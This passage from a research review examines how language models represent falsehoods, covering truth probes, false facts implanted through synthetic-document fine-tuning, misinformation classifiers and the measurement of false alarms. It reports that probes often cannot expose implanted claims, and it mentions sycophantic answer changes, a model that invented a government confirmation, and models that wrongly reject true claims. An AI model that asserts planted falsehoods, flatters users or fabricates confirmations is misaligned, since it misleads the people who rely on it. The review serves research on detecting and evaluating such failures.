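Models don't represent every kind of falsehood in the same way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed almost completely on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. The gap was smaller in base models. Probes trained on ordinary statements ranked an honest answer above a sycophantic one 74% of the time in the base version of the 70B model and 62% in the chat version, compared with 50% for guessing.

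A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains several truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of statement, and that a probe trained on narrow data finds a mixture of these.

They also tested whether these directions affect answers to factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Shifting activations along the specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and shifting them along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small compared with those that Marks and Tegmark obtained, but the models, methods and tasks all differed. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdict on a statement, while this experiment tried to change which answer the model favored. A direction that affects whether a model judges a statement to be true may have little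 effect on the answers it gives.

### What implanted falsehoods look like inside the model

Slocum and colleagues used probes to examine the false facts they had planted with synthetic documents. They trained a standard truth probe on the edited Llama 70B model's activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to questions with two possible answers, one that fit the planted claim and one that was true. They counted the planted claim as internalized only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

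By this measure, most planted claims looked like genuine knowledge and the facts they had replaced looked false, except with the most egregious claims.

However, claims introduced only through a persuasive prompt also mostly passed this test, and models often abandoned those claims when challenged. The standard probe therefore can't distinguish claims a model holds firmly from claims it accepts temporarily.

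In a second, stricter test, the team planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had planted nothing about. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested them on the remaining one. They labeled the planted falsehoods as false in this training, so the probes were trained to find any direction that would identify them as false.

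| Grade of planted claim | Standard probe | Probe trained to expose planted claims |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Mostly looks true | Can't expose any |
| Before the data ends | Mostly looks true | Can't expose three of five |
| Subtle | Mostly looks true | Can expose them |
| Egregious | Looks true less often | Can expose them |

There is therefore little evidence that a model trained on a plausible false claim still represents it as false. Linear probes of this kind could not separate most of those claims from real knowledge. If a false rumor about a recent event gets into the training data, developers probably can't rely on the model having an internal sign that the rumor is false, which they could use to detect it or build on in later training.

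When a claim contradicts basic knowledge, probes can still detect some trace of its falsehood in the model. These are also the claims for which disclaimers weakened belief. But the probed models were trained on documents without disclaimers, so we can't tell whether disclaimers would have left a stronger trace.

A model may not disbelieve a false claim even if a probe can expose it. Synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probe relied on this difference. When they broke one probe down into simpler features, some responded to how normal a text seemed, and others to hypothetical scenarios. They planted true facts alongside the false ones so that the probe wouldn't just detect that a claim came from synthetic documents. When the probe was trained without these true facts, it could expose more of the falsehoods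 about events before the model's training cutoff.

Another reason for caution is that a probe could detect traces of fine-tuning instead of falsity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations in ways that researchers can read. Its examples include planted claims about cake baking and Roman concrete. The shift was smaller when the researchers used fewer documents or mixed in unrelated text.

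Probes can also err in the opposite direction. Those that Ying and colleagues trained group "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with true statements, although it is true only within a story. So if a label led a model to learn a false document as fiction, a probe might still classify the document's claims as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more broadly that determining whether a model has adopted a planted belief is as hard as determining whether it holds any other belief. Role-play and sensitivity to context complicate both judgments.

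Researchers can also check a model without using its activations, by asking it about related facts. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. To predict which answers would stay correct, they multiplied the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but answers four related ones correctly 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% of the time, the score is about 0.71.

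Answers with high scores were more stable. When other agents applied pressure, the accuracy of a reasoning version of Qwen3 fell by 11.3% on the highest-scoring third of the facts and by 22.6% on the lowest-scoring third. A model that firmly rejects a myth should therefore also be right about related facts. Researchers can test this without deciding what the model believes.

### The same model before and after training

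A probe reading taken only after training can't show what the training changed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares readings from before and after fine-tuning on false facts. For each fact, the researchers calculated

margin = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. If true statements average 3, false ones −1, and s is 2, the margin is 2. If fine-tuning brings the averages to 1 and 0 with the same s, the margin falls to 0.5, but the truth still ranks above the planted claim. The researchers call this remaining margin the surviving belief in the true fact.

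When asked directly, all the fine-tuned models asserted the false fact they had trained on, but their margins differed. Among versions of Qwen 3.6-27B each trained on one false fact, those with a larger surviving margin were more misaligned. A model that states a falsehood while still representing the truth may therefore be worse in other respects than one that has internalized the falsehood. But this is a correlation across facts, and facts that are hard to overwrite may differ from others in ways that also affect misalignment.

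The training data in this study apparently carried no labels, since the researchers removed the system prompts before fine-tuning. To test the effect of a label with the same measurement, researchers could train one copy of a model on false documents with a disclaimer, another on the same documents without it, and a third on correction pairs about the same claims, then compare each copy's margin with the original model's. If the disclaimer preserved the margin but the model still asserted the claim, the label would have helped the model keep recognizing the claim as false without stopping it from asserting it. If correction pairs changed the model's answers but not its margin, they would have taught it a way of responding without teaching it anything new about what is true.

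## Whether the skill carries over to new falsehoods

Fact-checkers can label only falsehoods that already exist, so training on them is of limited use unless the model also gets better at recognizing new ones. Raza and colleagues trained a model on health claims, and it rejected many new false claims about science and politics, but they didn't test it on true ones. Researchers have been training misinformation classifiers on labeled falsehoods for much longer, more than a decade.

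### How classifiers learn from labeled misinformation

A misinformation classifier estimates the probability that a text is false, p(false). Developers often build one by adding a small layer to a pretrained language model. The layer turns the model's activations into p(false), much as a truth probe does.

The classifier's loss is −ln p(false) for a text labeled false and −ln(1 − p(false)) for any other text. Unlike a truth probe, a classifier trains on real articles or posts, and training may also change the underlying language model.

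The classifier is trained to predict the label, so it can't ignore the label the way a language model can ignore a disclaimer. It also never learns to write the false text. But it can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the true statements from the false ones, even a feature unrelated to truth.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, measured how well such a classifier works on unfamiliar articles. Their dataset, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles that 488 publishers released between 2017 and 2022. The labels come from a volunteer-run database that rates publishers, so every article from an unreliable publisher counts as unreliable, even if it is accurate. The researchers left one kind of article out of the training data, then tested the classifier on that kind. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds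 of error and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Left out of training | Score on familiar kinds | Score on the kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
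| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A new event did not by itself lower the classifiers' scores. The pandemic brought many new words, but publishers apparently wrote about it much as they wrote about everything else. Scores did drop across years, but Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the yearly collections differ in ways unrelated to how news changes. Classifiers trained on any year from 2020 to 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on the other two, and the worst scores came from testing on 2017.

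Unfamiliar kinds of publisher caused the largest drops. Conspiracy sites were easy to recognize even when the classifier's training data included none, probably because they cover different subjects. Questionable sources that imitate ordinary news were much harder to recognize.

Variety in the training data helped. When the researchers kept only the most prolific publisher of each type, the drop in performance on unseen publishers grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5, even though the classifier still trained on hundreds of thousands of articles. A developer who takes thousands of debunked claims from a few similar sources could have the same problem.

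### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier can score well on a dataset without learning anything about truth. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 misinformation datasets and checked many of them for shortcuts. In one test, they gave a simple classifier only the 40 most frequent words in a dataset. These words should reveal little about whether a claim is true, but in 12 datasets they predicted the labels suspiciously well.

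In the TruthSeeker2023 dataset, nearly all tweets that mentioned politicians were labeled false, and only the labels for tweets about Trump varied more. Tweets containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" were consistently labeled false, and tweets containing "marijuana" or "wealth" were always labeled true. In two older Twitter datasets, a classifier given only the time each tweet was posted scored above 80%, because the true and false tweets came from different periods. GPT-4, which had not been trained on these datasets, scored 67% and 56% on them without a web search.

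Correction pairs can contain the same shortcuts, since they come from the same kind of fact-checks.

Many claims also can't be judged from their text alone. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which doesn't identify the senator. Human experts and an AI annotator agreed that at least half of the claims in 29 datasets couldn't be judged without a search. A model trained on such claims without access to evidence can lower its loss only by memorizing them or learning shortcuts.

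A model's apparent mistakes need checking. Thibault and colleagues examined 100 cases in one dataset where GPT-4 with web search disagreed with a claim's official label. In 55 of them, two reviewers agreed that GPT-4's reasoning was valid.

### Language models as detectors

Many current detectors are general language models that a user asks to judge a claim. They don't learn a particular dataset's shortcuts, but they struggle with claims newer than their training data. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a sharp decline in performance on such claims. *CANDY* (2025) finds the same weakness with Chinese misinformation and describes a model that endorsed a false rumor and invented a confirmation from the local government.

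*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test that adds new claims every month. Its first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, divided almost equally into real, fake and ambiguous. The best models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1, chose the right label 81% to 82% of the time when given evidence published up to three days after the event, but only 52% to 56% of the time when the evidence stopped three days before it. They were therefore much better at comparing a claim with evidence about the event than at recognizing a new falsehood without such evidence.

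Some evidence suggests that models can recognize new falsehoods by their persuasion strategies. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified 48 such strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims from 51 languages. They added a summary of these strategies to GPT-4o-mini's prompt, along with a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. The model then rated the believability of 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its training data ended.

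On a seven-point scale, the average gap between the model's believability ratings for true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. Ratings rose for true claims and fell for false ones. The improvement was slightly larger on claims for which the model reported having no factual basis.

Without the reminder, learning about the strategies made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at telling true unfamiliar claims from false ones. Its gap between true and false claims fell from 0.88 to 0.44 points because it became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones.

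This supports Raza and colleagues' idea that misinformation has recurring patterns. But Guo and colleagues changed only the prompt, so training might not have the same effect. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the model may have relied partly on differences between machine-written and human-written text.

### Why a rejection rate can mislead

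Gemini's result would have been easy to miss in a test that used only false claims. The immunization experiments have the same problem. In those experiments, the average rejection rate for false claims rose from about 46% to 76%. The table combines those two figures with made-up rates for true claims.

| Model | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 10% | 36 points |
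| After training, more suspicious of everything | 76% | 40% | 36 points |
| After training, better at telling true from false | 76% | 12% | 64 points |

The last column shows Youden's index, which counts both kinds of error. It is 0 for a model that rejects everything, rejects nothing or guesses, and 100 for a model that makes no mistakes. The model in the second row scores no better on this index than before training, although it rejects 30 points more of the false claims.

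The index has a weakness, because it can change when a model merely becomes more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from caution, offers an alternative:

d′ = z(share of false claims rejected) − z(share of true claims rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. The first model in the table has a d′ of 1.18 and the second 0.96, so the second is slightly worse. If the first model rejected claims more readily, with no change in ability, so that it rejected 76% of false claims, it would also reject about 32% of true ones. The difference between these shares would be 44 points, 8 more than before.

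Researchers can avoid this problem if the model can rate claims instead of just accepting or rejecting them. They can then use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. The full briefing on persuasion strategies raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC from 0.68 to about 0.81.

A habit of answering "no" can also look like skill. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned toward "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models still strongly favor one answer, though for some it is "yes".

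How much false alarms matter depends on how rare falsehoods are. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether twelve language models could tell genuine academic references from fabricated or altered ones. The table includes four of the models. Its last column assumes that 2% of references are fabricated, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

| Model | Bad references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Difference | Flags that would be correct |
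|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 42.6 points | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 42.6 points | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 75.5 points | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 20.9 points | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 caught almost as many bad references as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also flagged most of the genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 differ in the same way, like the first two models in the made-up table. GPT-5.1 caught far more bad references than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about 24 of every 25 of its flags would be false alarms.

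### When models reject the truth

Models are most likely to mistake true statements for false ones when the statements are new to them. Kim and colleagues also tested models on genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of these papers, and eight of the twelve models flagged between 60% and 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 flagged only 12% and 7%, but their training data was also the most recent, so they may have seen some of the papers. Reminding models of their cutoff date reduced false alarms, mostly because the models more often declined to give a verdict.

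Improbable events cause similar mistakes. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that labeled a video of a real construction accident as fake because it treated the injury as highly improbable.

How often a model mistakes real news for fake can also depend on the subject. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on genuine articles without giving them outside evidence. GPT-5.2 classified 20.9% of the entertainment stories as fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news, and the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes with either kind. Rewriting 50 entertainment stories in a more serious style didn't help, and GPT-5.2 classified more of the rewritten versions as fake. In some of the mistaken verdicts, the models treated claims about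 private life as impossible to verify or entertainment journalism as generally untrustworthy.

Attempts to make models more careful can add to these errors. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini-3.6-Flash about misinformation, the share of false notices it acted on fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it carried out correctly also fell, from 89% to 48%. The difference between the two rates shrank from 60 points to 41, so by this measure the warning made the model worse overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference rose slightly, from 21 points to 25.

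Fine-tuning on false and genuine notices, which Kanaan and colleagues tested on unfamiliar scams and false claims, did much better.

| Model | Test | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on false and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rates the message first | 2 points | 69 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No rating | 2 points | 28 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rates the message first | 1 point | 68 points |
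| Gemma-2-9B | No rating | 1 point | 55 points |

Each figure is again the share of genuine requests carried out correctly minus the share of false messages acted on. Training on both kinds of notice improved this difference in every row, although the 28 points for Llama come from runs that varied widely. This is good evidence that training on labeled falsehoods can help with unseen ones, and that the gain doesn't come only from general suspicion. However, the models used the same set of tools in training and testing, and scams contain clues that false statements about history or medicine may lack.

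### An experiment that could settle the question

To isolate the effect of labeled falsehoods, researchers could pair 5,000 false claims with 5,000 true ones, with the claims in each pair differing as little as possible. They would train each model to answer every claim with a short verdict.

| Model | Training claims | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled falsehoods | 5,000 true and 5,000 false | Correct |
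| Truth only | 10,000 true, covering the same subjects | All "true" |
| Shuffled labels | Same as for the labeled model | Same number of each, assigned at random |
| Untrained | None | None |

The three trained models would start as copies of the same model and receive the same number of tokens and training steps. Before training, the team could run Thibault and colleagues' check on the data to make sure common words or dates don't reveal the answers.

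The truth-only model shows how much of any improvement comes from extra practice and extra facts. It would probably learn to answer "true" too readily, as Kanaan and colleagues' control models learned to act on everything. The comparison should therefore use both the share of claims each model rejects and AUC, based on the probability each model gives to "true".

The shuffled model is trained on the same falsehoods with just as many "false" labels, but its labels contain no information about truth. If it rejects as many new false claims as the labeled model, the training has mainly taught both to contradict people. Shuffled labels could damage a model by teaching it to deny facts, so the labeled model must also outperform the truth-only model.

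All four models would then judge new true and false claims that began to circulate after the training claims were collected. A later date doesn't guarantee that a claim requires new knowledge, because *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that older facts are often enough to settle recent claims. The test should therefore keep two groups apart:

- Claims that older facts can settle would show whether a model applies what it knows to an unfamiliar falsehood.
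- Claims about events after the model's training data ends would show how much it relies on wording and plausibility. Here "I can't tell" is often the best answer, so researchers should count it separately.

Both groups should include surprising truths, subjects missing from the training data, and claims from unfamiliar sources. Half of the questions should be worded so that "yes" rejects the claim. The researchers should also ask open-ended questions on the same subjects, since a model that recognizes a falsehood may still assert it.

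The answer key also needs to record when each answer is true. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They found that the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so they recorded when each verdict applied. They also labeled which claims answered the question directly, and all six models they tested were worse at verifying these claims than at verifying side details.

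Checking each claim from scratch cost Niwa and colleagues about $7.50. At that price, a test with 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims would cost $15,000. If a model rejected 76% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones, the standard error of that 36-point difference would be about 2 points, compared with nearly 5 points for a test with 200 of each. Researchers would also need to train each model several times, because results can vary widely between runs.
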